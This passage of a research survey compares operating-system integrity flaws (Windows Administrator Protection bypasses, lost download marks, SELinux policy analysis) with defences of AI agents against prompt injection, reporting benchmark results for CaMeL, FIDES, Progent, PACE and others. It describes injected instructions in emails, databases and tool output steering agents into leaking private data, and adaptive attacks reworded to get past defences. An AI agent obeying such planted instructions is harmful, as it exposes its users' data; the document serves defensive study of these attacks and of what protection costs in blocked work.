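Much of the trouble comes from the design of the two tokens. An administrator's ordinary and elevated programs run under the same account, so they share a profile, including her personal folder and Windows registry settings. A medium-integrity program can therefore change a setting that a high-integrity program later reads. Windows left out Biba's ban on reading less trusted data, which would have prevented this.

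### Administrator Protection and its nine bypasses

Microsoft introduced Administrator Protection in Windows 11 version 25H2 and intended it to be a real security boundary. Elevated programs run under a hidden second account, the shadow administrator, which has its own profile and no password. Windows can ask users to confirm each elevation with their own password, fingerprint or face. Administrator Protection removes automatic elevation, so every elevation to administrator should produce a prompt.

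Microsoft asked Forshaw to help look for flaws before the release. He found nine ways to get administrator rights without a prompt, and Microsoft fixed all nine, some before the release and others in later security updates.

Five of them came from accessibility features, as Forshaw explains in a second post for Project Zero. Windows stops a program from controlling the windows of another program at a higher integrity level. A screen reader needs that control, because otherwise a blind user could not operate anything that runs as administrator. Since Vista, a Windows service has therefore started accessibility programs with a permission called UI Access, usually at high integrity. The service shows no prompt, because the user may need the accessibility program to answer one.

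To keep malware from using this exception, the service requires the program file to declare that it needs the permission, carry a signature that the computer trusts, and sit in a folder that only administrators can change. These checks had gaps. For example, the service accepted a folder where ordinary users could install signed apps. It also checked one version of a file's location and then used another to start the program.

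Even a perfect check of the file would not have been enough, because the accessibility program in the original design ran at high integrity but still used the ordinary user's profile. A less trusted program could therefore influence it through that user's settings. High integrity then let the accessibility program take over other high-integrity programs on the same desktop, including those of the shadow administrator, which bypassed the protection of the separate profile. Microsoft has since changed these programs to run under a restricted version of the shadow administrator's identity.

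Another of the nine bypasses combined parts that were harmless separately. Forshaw had known for years about a weakness in how Windows prepares a login session. Under the old system, all of a user's elevated programs shared one session, and Windows always finished preparing it before an attacker could interfere. Administrator Protection creates a new session for each elevation, and Microsoft had kept an old function working for compatibility. Together, these changes let an attacker interfere before the new session was ready.

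Several of the bypasses were already publicly known as flaws in User Account Control. Forshaw thinks more rigorous testing during development would have caught many of these. His nine bypasses come from one expert's search, so we can't tell from them how many flaws remain.

A misleading prompt does not count as a bypass under Forshaw's assumption that an attacker crosses the boundary only by avoiding the prompt or by taking over the shadow administrator's files or programs. He notes that the program named in a prompt may not reveal what is about to happen. The boundary therefore still relies on the user's judgement.

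As of 1 December 2025, Microsoft had disabled Administrator Protection while it dealt with an application compatibility problem. Forshaw thinks the problem is unlikely to be related to the flaws he described.

### Files that lose their download mark

Windows also labels data. When a browser saves a file from the internet, it attaches the Mark of the Web, a short record that the file came from outside. Microsoft Office opens marked documents in a restricted view, and Windows may warn the user before it runs a marked program.

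The mark works only if every program that unpacks or copies the file passes the mark on. Until November 2022, Windows did not pass it from a downloaded disk image to the files inside. The archive program 7-Zip had a similar flaw until late 2024. It could leave files unmarked if they came from an archive inside another archive. Attackers used both flaws before they were fixed.

In each case, Windows treated a stranger's file like one the user had made. A program that handled the file had dropped its mark, and Windows trusts unmarked files by default, so the file became trusted without anyone deciding to trust it. As with the bypasses, these flaws don't show what share of downloaded files lost their marks.

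### What SELinux policies let into trusted programs

SELinux, a Linux security system, allows a more systematic check. It gives every program and file a type, and its policy has thousands of rules that list what each type of program may do to each type of file. Researchers can therefore compute every route by which the policy lets untrusted data reach a trusted program, without waiting for an attack.

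Jaeger, Sailer and Zhang (2003), in *Analyzing Integrity Protection in the SELinux Example Policy*, did this for a policy that administrators used as a starting point for their own. It had more than 50,000 statements. Their tool, Gokyo, looks for information flows, which the group's later work defines like this:

flow(s₁, s₂) holds if there is an object o that s₁ may modify and s₂ may read.

Biba's rules allow data to flow from program s₁ to program s₂ only if s₁'s integrity level is at least as high as s₂'s, or i(s₁) ≥ i(s₂), so a flow from an untrusted program to a trusted one is a conflict. The researchers could resolve it by trusting the sending program too, removing that program from the system, filtering the data or taking away a permission.

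Jaeger and colleagues began with 12 types of program that a web server would have to trust. The policy contained too many conflicts to consider at once, so they worked through them in small groups. By the end, the trusted set had grown to 30 types, and they had excluded another 25 from the system. Some trusted programs could also access all files on the machine, which they probably seldom needed to do. The researchers left open whether programs could filter all the remaining untrusted input.

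*Toward Automated Information-Flow Integrity Verification for Security-Critical Applications* (Shankar, Jaeger and Sailer, 2006) examined the policy that came with Fedora Core 4, a version of Linux. It focused on OpenSSH, which includes `sshd`, the remote login server that LOMAC had exempted from its rules. The OpenSSH developers had already split it into privileged and unprivileged parts.

A login server has to accept input from strangers, so a complete ban would be useless. Shankar and colleagues instead used a rule based on Clark and Wilson's model. Let I be one particular input of a program, such as its network connection:

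if flow(s₁, s₂, I) and not filter(s₂, I), then i(s₁) ≥ i(s₂).

Untrusted data may enter a trusted program only through an input that the programmer has marked as filtered. A modified version of SELinux gives the program permission to read untrusted data only while it opens one of those inputs. The rest of the program keeps the stricter permissions.

Fifteen read permissions for OpenSSH's privileged parts remained in question after the conflicts that required only knowledge of the system had been resolved. The server needed 3 of these permissions. One of the unnecessary ones let the privileged parts read from terminals that 200 untrusted types of program could write to.

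This is the closest figure to a rate in the operating-system evidence, but it counts permissions, and an unused permission upgrades nothing. Shankar and colleagues also note that not every insecure flow leads to a hole that an attacker can use. Their tool can miss real problems too, because it checks that a programmer has marked an input as filtered but not that the filter works.

To get closer to actual attacks, Vijayakumar, Schiffman and Jaeger (2012), in *Integrity Walls*, monitored running programs in the Ubuntu 10.04 desktop and recorded where each one read something an adversary could control. They found previously unknown flaws, including one in a startup script that had been available since 2006. They argue that developers often leave such places undefended because they don't know where all of them are.

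Android phones also use SELinux, along with other kinds of access control, and can have hundreds of thousands of rules. *PolyScope* (2020) describes a tool that finds integrity violations, in which an adversary may write to something a victim may read. The tool then determines which attack operations the adversary could perform in each case, so that analysts can set aside the violations that allow none.

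*IFCIL* (2022) reports checks on three SELinux policies, including one from OpenWrt, a version of Linux for routers and similar devices. The checks found flows from probably untrusted types to some of the system's security components. The researchers were still investigating whether those types were untrusted and whether the flows were harmful.

### Adaptive tests of agent defences

In an adaptive test, the attacker changes the attack in response to the defence. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues compared seven designs that protect an agent from outside the model, including CaMeL, FIDES and the Dual LLM pattern. They attacked only one, Progent, with a small open model as the agent. These are the averages over three runs:

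| Application | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A second language model writes Progent's rules and can loosen them after seeing the results of the agent's earlier calls. The adaptive attack targeted this model. It did worse overall than the standard attack, possibly because making the request sound harmless to the rule-writing model also made it less persuasive to the agent. The office tests don't show how well Progent blocks attacks, since the agent ignored those attacks even without a defence.

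Because Narisetty and colleagues did not sort the successful attacks by cause, their results can't show whether the rules were too loose from the start, the second model loosened them, or the code failed to enforce them. Progent also doesn't track where the data in a tool call came from, so the test provides no evidence about integrity labels.

A broader test covered four designs of this general kind. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, had a language model rewrite each attack up to six times, telling it only how often earlier versions had succeeded. They ran 389 attack cases against each combination of defence and agent model. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded with two of their five models:

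| Defence | GPT-4o-mini, fixed attack | GPT-4o-mini, adaptive | GPT-5.4-mini, fixed attack | GPT-5.4-mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 6.9% | 8.7% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 1.8% |

PIGuard is a text filter that removes sentences it classifies as attacks. DRIFT plans tool calls in advance and uses a model to judge departures from the plan. ROPE blocks a call if a sensitive argument came from untrusted content.

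PIGuard seemed perfect against one attack but not the other. The attack's wording made little difference to CaMeL and ROPE, because they check where data came from. Across all five models, neither attack succeeded more than 9.0 per cent of the time against Progent, DRIFT or CaMeL.

Each attack succeeded seven times against CaMeL with GPT-5.4-mini, always in the travel tests. Ma and colleagues do not explain these cases. They argue that rewording cannot defeat CaMeL or ROPE if the policies are correct, so one possible cause is a gap in the policies. Another is that some attacks needed only to change what the user read, which CaMeL's designers never claimed to prevent.

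Even if 389 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could be as high as about 3/389, or 0.8 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The 389 test cases reused the same tasks and are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. The attacker also did not know which defence was in use, whereas someone who had read CaMeL's policies could target their weakest rule.

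An attack success rate of zero may not be due to the enforcement. *Language-Based Agent Control* reports that in tests of CaMeL and its own system, every model resisted all 105 attacks even with the policies switched off.

Attacks succeed more often when the user leaves more of the task to the data. With no defence, the adaptive attack on GPT-4o-mini worked 32.3 per cent of the time when the user specified everything, 60.5 per cent when the agent had to read a detail such as the payee from a document, and 79.2 per cent when the user let the document determine the whole action. With Progent, the figures were 3.1, 10.1 and 8.3 per cent. The last group contained only 24 attack cases, so the difference between 10.1 and 8.3 means little. For tasks in that group, Progent often allowed only tools that read data, which stops an attacker but may also stop the user's task.

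### When the policy or the label is at fault

Other recent tests give clearer evidence about causes. In *GitLost*, discussed earlier, an agent used permitted tools to post a private file in public. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) finds the same weakness in controlled tests. A policy that checked only a message's destination let the agent send a secret to an approved destination. The guard could have examined the content, but its rule did not require it to, so the researchers blame the policy's coverage and not the idea of checking an agent's requests.

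In the same work, a check that compared outgoing text with lines from a protected source missed secrets that appeared in another form. Both cases are leaks and so concern confidentiality, but an integrity check can fail in the same two ways. The researchers wrote the test cases themselves and warn against treating the results as estimates for real systems.

Moving a good design to a new setting can also leave gaps in its policy. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and the central idea of CaMeL to agents that run shell commands. In tests with five models and 200 cases for each combination, neither adaptation reduced successful attacks by a distinguishable amount. A shell is much harder to cover than a set of narrow tools because one command can read files, change them and contact a server. The researchers limit the finding to their own adaptations, which did not include the full CaMeL system.

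Data can lose its trust label when it passes from one part of a system to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes an attack in which an attacker's instruction, stored as text in a database, reaches a separate email agent. The email agent's planner reads the instruction directly and can be steered into sending out private data. CaMeL's separation protects a planner only from data that the system has labeled untrusted, and a message from another agent may look like an ordinary request.

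*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) shows how a label can disappear within one agent. The system checks labels when a tool receives data through a special reference. But by default, an agent with permission to read the data gets it as plain text and can pass that text to another tool without the label. A stricter setting gives the agent only the reference. In the tests, this stopped the agent from passing on the text without its label, as long as the agent had no other way to get the text.

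*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested a tracker called NeuroTaint on 400 constructed scenarios. The tracker missed 13 cases in which untrusted data had influenced an action and raised 16 false alarms. In three of the misses, the untrusted text had changed what the agent did but left little trace in the arguments of the final tool call. Most of the false alarms came from text that only covered the same topic or that the model could have known already. When the tracker misses a flow, the result keeps a trusted label, which amounts to an upgrade that nobody approved. These error rates apply to the chosen scenarios and may not hold for a working agent.

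### Which causes carry over to agents

Most of the cases fit under five causes, although some could go in more than one row:

| Cause | Operating systems | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Files that lost their download mark | Untrusted text that reached another agent's planner; unlabelled tools that count as trusted |
| Over-broad exception | Automatic elevation; accessibility programs at high integrity; OpenSSH's unneeded permissions | An access token that covered private repositories; rules that accept any content for an approved destination |
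| Flawed broker | The service that checked one file location and used another | No confirmed case in these tests |
| Weak check | A list of protected folders with a gap | Text matching that misses changed wording; filters that recognise only familiar attacks |
| Human error | People who approved Vista's prompts out of habit | Testers who approved dangerous commands |

Shared profiles do not fit neatly into any row. Windows had no rule against reading less trusted data, so the program could read the settings even though the labels were correct and it had no special exception.

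Agents have almost the same problem with wrong labels. An old email tool that returns no label is like an archive program that drops the download mark, because in both cases the default determines what happens next. But an archive program keeps a file's contents the same, whereas a language model rewrites what it reads, so a later check may fail to identify the text.

People also write over-broad exceptions for the same reasons as before, to reduce prompts and keep existing software working. An agent's rules are easier to check if it has only a few narrow tools and no shell. A team can review the rules for twenty tools by hand, which nobody could do for the 50,000 statements in the SELinux policy.

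The empty entry for brokers is only weak evidence that they are safe, because these tests were mostly designed to find attacks on the model. The Windows service was flawed because it approved one thing and used another. GitHub's workflows have a similar flaw if an outsider can edit an issue after a maintainer approves it. A developer can prevent this by making the approval valid only for the exact text the maintainer approved.

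Some of the Windows causes come from how people use a desktop. A planner and a quarantined model don't need to share windows, settings or a login session, and neither needs a screen reader. But if both can write to the same memory, it works like a shared profile, and the planner may later read a note that a stranger influenced. Agents that operate a computer through its screen also reintroduce the shared desktop, unless they get a separate session.

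## What useful work is lost

Checks that block a stranger's requests also block some of the user's own. In a 2025 test by Costa and colleagues, an ordinary GPT-4o agent completed about 84 per cent of a set of simulated everyday tasks. With a floating level and policy checks, the same agent completed about 42 per cent. With FIDES, which also hides untrusted text from the planner, it completed about 50 per cent. Better models have since closed part of the gap. But in some tasks the untrusted data has to determine the action, and the policy would stop even a perfect model from completing them.

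### AgentDojo and the choice of labels

These figures come from AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings (office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack). For example, the agent may have to book a hotel if its rating is above 4, or add Alice to the Slack channel with the fewest messages. After each run, a program checks whether the agent achieved the user's goal. The security tests also place an attacker's instructions in the data the agent reads, and another program checks whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal.

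AgentDojo has no integrity labels, so Costa et al. added them, marking a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. Some attacks arrive in the body of an email, so every email body became untrusted. In the mailbox example, the nine colleagues' emails would have been labelled U along with the stranger's. Fields that no attack used, such as bank transaction amounts, counted as trusted. A company that trusted its own staff's email would lose fewer tasks than in these results, and one that distrusted transaction amounts would lose more.

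They also wrote policies for 27 tools. Twenty-one of these, including the ones that send money, delete files and book hotels, work only in a trusted context. Five others, such as those that send messages and create calendar events, also work in an untrusted context if everyone who receives the content may already read it and it contains no untrusted link. The last tool, which adds people to a calendar event, requires both a trusted context and content that meets those rules.

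None of these policies requires trusted arguments, so FIDES can send a summary of a stranger's text. A stricter policy would block many more tasks.

### Results in the four settings

These are the completion rates with GPT-4o and no attacks, averaged over five runs:

| Setting | Tasks | Data-dependent tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
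| Office work | 40 | 2 | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 20 | 2 | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 16 | 7 | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 21 | 9 | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | | | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

The average gives the 16 banking tasks as much weight as the 40 office tasks. Weighting every task equally changes the averages only slightly, to 82, 41 and 52 per cent.

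Banking and Slack lost the most, partly because many of their tasks are data-dependent. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment or update the user's details. The file is untrusted, so reading it lowers the context's integrity level, and the policy then blocks the payment. In Slack, even channel names are untrusted, so an agent that reads the list of channels to find the quietest one can no longer add Alice to that channel.

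The ordinary agent with checks also failed many tasks that are not data-dependent, because of label creep. FIDES avoids much of that creep, so it did better in banking, Slack and office work.

Travel is the exception because many of its tasks need only tools that the policy allows in an untrusted context, so the checks rarely interfered. The ordinary agent scored slightly higher with the checks than without them, though the difference is small enough to be chance. FIDES did much worse than the ordinary agent on these tasks because GPT-4o often mishandled the hidden data, and hiding it brought little benefit.

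In return for the lost tasks, the checks cut successful attacks on the ordinary agent from 152 to none, by Costa and colleagues' own count. AgentDojo's scoring still showed about 20 successes, and they examined each one. In some, the policy had blocked the tool call but the benchmark counted the attempt. In others, the attack did something the policy allows, such as creating a calendar event with no guests, or only added a sentence praising a destination to the agent's reply. The zero therefore means that no attack violated these policies.

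Attacks also reduce how much work an unprotected agent gets done, because an agent that follows the attacker's instructions often neglects the user's. Under attack, the unprotected agent's average fell from 84 to 72 per cent, while FIDES with checks stayed at 50, so the loss from protection shrank from 34 percentage points to 22.

### Two figures for the cost of FIDES

Costa and colleagues state near the start of their paper that the extra machinery in FIDES reduces task completion by only 6.3 per cent, but their GPT-4o results show a gap of 23.7 points. Both figures are correct, and both compare FIDES with the ordinary agent when the policy checks are off. The smaller figure comes from o1, a 2024 OpenAI reasoning model that was much better than GPT-4o at working with variables.

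Neither figure includes the effect of the checks themselves, without which FIDES gives no guarantee. The published averages allow the whole loss to be split in two:

| | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| FIDES with checks | 50.0% | 60.8% |
| Lost by hiding data | 23.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Lost by enforcing the policy | 10.6 points | 16.8 points |
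| Total lost | 34.3 points | 23.2 points |

The better model, o1, reduced the total loss by about a third. It lost much less from hiding data, but more from the checks. A likely reason is that o1 was better at noticing when it had to open a variable and act on the contents. The policy blocked that action when the checks were on, so tasks that counted as completed without the checks were lost.

### Losses that a better model can recover

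Some of the failures were mistakes by the planner, GPT-4o. It confused variable names, read data it did not need, and failed to use the quarantined model on some tasks, though it used it correctly on others. A more capable planner should make fewer of these mistakes without any change to the policy.

Other losses follow from the policy. If the user asks the agent to pay whatever bill is in a file, the file has to determine the payment, and a policy that requires a trusted context has to refuse. Costa and colleagues expect a perfect planner to complete every data-independent task under their policies. That gives a rough ceiling for each setting:

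| Setting | Data-independent tasks | FIDES with checks, GPT-4o | FIDES with checks, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 95.0% | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 90.0% | 41.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 56.2% | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 57.1% | 47.6% | 54.3% |

In banking and Slack, o1 reached or nearly reached the ceiling. A better model would gain little there unless someone changed the labels or the policy, or the user approved some of the blocked actions. In office work and travel, a better model could do much better than o1.

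The ceiling is only approximate, because a planner can pass some AgentDojo tasks by luck. One banking task asks how much the user spent on a New Year's gift. The planner couldn't see the payment descriptions, but only one payment fell on 1 January, so it guessed correctly that this was the gift. In another task, the right outcome was to do nothing, so a planner that could see nothing passed by taking no action.

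Such guesses inflated some of the GPT-4o results. Costa and colleagues also tested a stricter planner that could not inspect variables or query a quarantined model. It averaged about 46 per cent with GPT-4o but only 18 per cent with o1, the stronger model. Its instructions were to stop if it needed hidden data, and o1 probably followed them more often. An agent that stops and explains what it lacks is more useful than one that guesses, but this benchmark gives it a lower score.

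More tasks could also be possible with typed answers, which these tests left out. A single trusted yes or no might have been enough to complete some of the data-dependent tasks.

Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested Prompt Flow Integrity in 2025. With GPT-4o, an ordinary agent completed 81.4 per cent of the tasks in their version of AgentDojo, and an agent using Prompt Flow Integrity completed 61.9 per cent. These scores are not directly comparable with those of FIDES, because Kim and colleagues changed some of the travel tasks to rely on reviews, which attackers can easily fake. Their agent also asked the user about 1.5 questions per task and completed some tasks only if the user agreed.

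Prompt Flow Integrity examined 108 tasks, across four models, that the ordinary agent had completed and its own agent had not. In 55 per cent of them, the planner misused the name of a hidden value, for example by passing it to a tool in the wrong form. In another 21 per cent, it asked the untrusted agent a poor question. Better models or training could therefore fix about three quarters of the losses. The share is higher than for FIDES partly because Prompt Flow Integrity lets the user approve outside text as instructions, so fewer tasks are impossible from the start.

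### CaMeL and Language-Based Agent Control on 2026 models

GPT-4o and o1 are now several generations old. Results from 2026 are patchier, but Kolluri and colleagues found that with GPT-5, an agent that plans around the labels can finish many more tasks without human approval than plain FIDES.

*Language-Based Agent Control* covers more recent models, though only on Slack, one of the two hardest settings. It compares its own system with CaMeL, each with its policies on and off. The table shows how many of the 21 tasks they completed without an attack:

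| Model | CaMeL, policies off | CaMeL, policies on | Language-Based Agent Control, policies off | Language-Based Agent Control, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 15 | 5 | 18 | 10 |
| Opus 4.8 | 16 | 6 | 16 | 9 |
| GPT 5.4 | 17 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| Sonnet 5 | 13 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

With the policies turned on, CaMeL still completed 9 to 12 fewer of the 21 tasks, and the other system completed 6 to 8 fewer. CaMeL ran in its strict mode, but its normal mode gave almost the same results. Language-Based Agent Control uses a low-water-mark policy.

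Language-Based Agent Control completed more tasks than CaMeL with policies on, probably because its subagents can choose a next step after seeing the data, which CaMeL's planner cannot do. A difference of three or four tasks out of 21 could be chance, but the advantage held across the 105 combinations of task and attack, of which Language-Based Agent Control completed 40 to 52 with policies on and CaMeL 22 to 30.

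FIDES completed 54 per cent of the Slack tasks with o1, while Language-Based Agent Control completed 38 to 48 per cent with far stronger models. This suggests that stronger models alone have not removed the loss on these tasks, nearly half of which are data-dependent. It does not show that FIDES is the better design, because the two systems use different labels and policies.

In tests that forced subagents to obey any attack they read, the system completed 40 to 48 per cent of the user's tasks with policies on. With policies off, it completed 67 to 76 per cent, but up to 42 per cent of the attacks succeeded.

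### PACE and its much smaller loss

Li and colleagues report a very different result for PACE. They tested it on the whole of AgentDojo with three 2026 models. The last two columns show the share of attacks that succeeded in each system's worst test:

| Model | No defence | CaMeL | PACE | Attacks past CaMeL | Attacks past PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 73.8% | 57.0% | 72.1% | 36.1% | 8.1% |
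| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.7% | 60.0% | 75.3% | 28.1% | 5.1% |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 62.6% | 35.1% | 59.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

PACE lost at most three percentage points, but it let some attacks through. It uses one check to block a call if untrusted or secret data could have reached it, and another to compare the call's effects with what the user's request authorised. The tested version can restore a call that the first check blocked if the second check accepts it. Li and colleagues' proofs apply to a stricter version, which they did not test.

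A further experiment shows how much task completion depends on that override. On 198 AgentDojo cases with Qwen, the undefended agent completed 76.8 per cent of the user's tasks. With only the check on where data came from, which tests whether untrusted data could have influenced a call, it completed 13.6 per cent. With only the check on what the user had authorised, it completed 64.6 per cent, and with the full system 67.2 per cent. The stricter version of PACE cannot override the first check, so it might lose much more than three points.

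The loss isn't always small, either. On 60 cases from AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks, the full system cut the completion rate from 66.7 to 33.3 per cent. On the complete benchmark, the loss was under three percentage points.

The CaMeL figures in the table should be read with caution. In Li and colleagues' tests, up to 36 per cent of attacks got past CaMeL, whereas none did in the tests for *Language-Based Agent Control*. The tests used different models, but a gap this large suggests that the two groups were not enforcing the same thing. Li and colleagues' adaptation of CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn with two of the three models.

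Their adaptation of FIDES to WASP, the web-browsing benchmark, raises the same doubt. It completed 0 to 60 per cent of tasks, compared with 79 to 87 per cent for the undefended agent, although Kolluri and colleagues had expected FIDES to do well there. FIDES may be hard for others to adapt, which is a real drawback, but the result is weaker evidence of how the original would perform.

### Tokens, delay and the work of writing policies

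A split agent makes extra model calls, which take time and money. With Prompt Flow Integrity, the average AgentDojo task took 8.9 seconds instead of 5.5, used 91 per cent more tokens and cost about 3 cents instead of 1.6. On a set of tasks that use shell commands, the delay rose by 215 per cent and token use by 254 per cent. Much of that increase came from the planner, which kept issuing new commands when the untrusted agent could not answer a question, as if a file were missing or a permission were wrong.

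Costa and colleagues published no comparable figures for FIDES. They had not tried to make it efficient, and its planner can ask the quarantined model only one question at a time, so batching the questions would save some of the extra calls. Language-Based Agent Control took about three times as long as CaMeL on AgentDojo, mainly because it calls the model again after reading data. Those repeated calls also let it complete more tasks.

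A restriction can sometimes save work. In another test of Language-Based Agent Control, an agent compiled lists of computer science papers and could write only entries that came directly from DBLP, a bibliographic database. None of its 925 citations had a wrong author, year or DOI (a paper's permanent identifier), while an ordinary agent with web search got 19 of 1,002 wrong and used about 65 times as many input tokens. The two agents had different tools, so the restriction was not the only reason for the saving. But the restricted agent could move entries with ordinary code, without reading and retyping them.

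Labels and policies take human work too. Costa and colleagues wrote wrappers around AgentDojo's tools to label the results, chose a policy for each of the 27 tools, and tuned the planner's instructions by hand on the office tasks. Kim and colleagues also wrote their policies by hand. Neither group reports how long this took. The benchmark's tools are fixed, but a company would have to repeat some of this work whenever it added or changed a tool.

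*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 defences published up to October 2025. Thirty-three needed extra computation, 18 of them because they called another language model. Seven required large changes to the agent's structure, and ten relied on people to write policies or approve actions.

Wang and colleagues also measured eight defences with GPT-4o-mini. Task Shield, which has a model check each action against the user's task, took three times as long as the undefended agent. Progent took less time than the undefended agent, but only because it often refused early, and it completed fewer than 30 per cent of the tasks. A short running time can therefore be a sign of lost work. Wang and colleagues did not test FIDES, CaMeL or Prompt Flow Integrity, so these figures don't directly measure the performance of systems that split the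 agent.

### Tasks that the benchmark leaves out

Wang and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks make defences look better than they are. They examined five, including AgentDojo, and concluded that none contains tasks in which the agent must decide what to do from data it reads along the way. By their count, 34 of the 41 defences could not handle such tasks on their own. Because the benchmarks omit these tasks, a defence can ignore outside text with little effect on its score.

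They overstate the case for AgentDojo, since Costa and colleagues classify 20 of its 97 tasks as data-dependent. But the general point stands, because the share of data-dependent tasks strongly affects the result. Judging by the four settings, a company whose work resembles the banking tasks would lose far more to the policy than one whose work resembles the office tasks. Wang and colleagues mention following the instructions in a project's README file as a common real task, and the policy might block most of the work of an agent that does this all day.

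AgentDojo's tasks are also short. When Kim and colleagues had an agent ask permission before every tool call, it asked about four times per task. A floating level does more damage in a long run, because it never rises again. Suppose that each step has a 5 per cent chance of bringing in something untrusted. The chance that the context is still trusted after n steps is

0.95ⁿ,

which is 81 per cent after four steps, 60 per cent after ten and 8 per cent after fifty. Hiding data in variables helps, but a long task also gives the planner more occasions to open one. None of these AgentDojo results shows how completion rates change as tasks get longer.

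The loss in coding needs to be measured separately. Much of a coding agent's work is data-dependent, because it reads error messages, documentation and other people's code before deciding what to change. The bug-fixing agent that received only a file and line numbers fixed less than a third as many bugs as usual. That restriction was stricter than a label check, so a label check may cause a smaller loss, but AgentDojo doesn't provide a better estimate.

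PRUDENTIA's good results on WASP are weak evidence of how well it would handle harder browsing tasks. WASP doesn't test tasks in which strangers' text must influence a purchase, such as comparing reviews on ten sites and ordering the best product.

### Whether the protection is worth the loss

*Language-Based Agent Control* defends its high rate of blocked tasks by arguing that its checks never miss an action that breaks the policy, so a person can safely review only the blocked calls. On this view, blocked tasks are a reasonable trade-off for a guarantee that holds however cleverly the attacker writes.

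Whether the price is reasonable depends on the task. Let V be the value of completing one, L the damage from a successful attack, and q the chance that a task meets an attack that would succeed without the checks. If completion falls from u₀ to u₁, the checks are worth having when

q × L > (u₀ − u₁) × V.

With o1, FIDES with checks completed about 23 percentage points fewer tasks. If a successful attack does 1,000 times as much damage as a completed task is worth, the checks are worth using when more than about one task in 4,300 would otherwise lead to such an attack. If the damage is only ten times the value of a task, the threshold rises to about one in 43. This leaves out the extra time and tokens, but it suggests that the policy is worth enforcing for payments at much lower attack rates than for restaurant bookings.

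With the checks in place, better models lose fewer tasks to mishandled variables, but they also need the checks less because they resist more attacks on their own. If a model already resists every attack, as in the standard Slack tests, the checks block some of the user's tasks without adding any protection.

Protection has no benefit once users turn it off. An agent that completes only half of what people ask will annoy them, and the quickest fix is to disable whatever is blocking it. Most Claude Code users have at some point silenced prompts that only interrupted them, and they would have a stronger reason to disable a policy that blocks the task entirely.

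None of these studies followed people who used an agent with enforced labels in their daily work, so the size of this effect is unknown.
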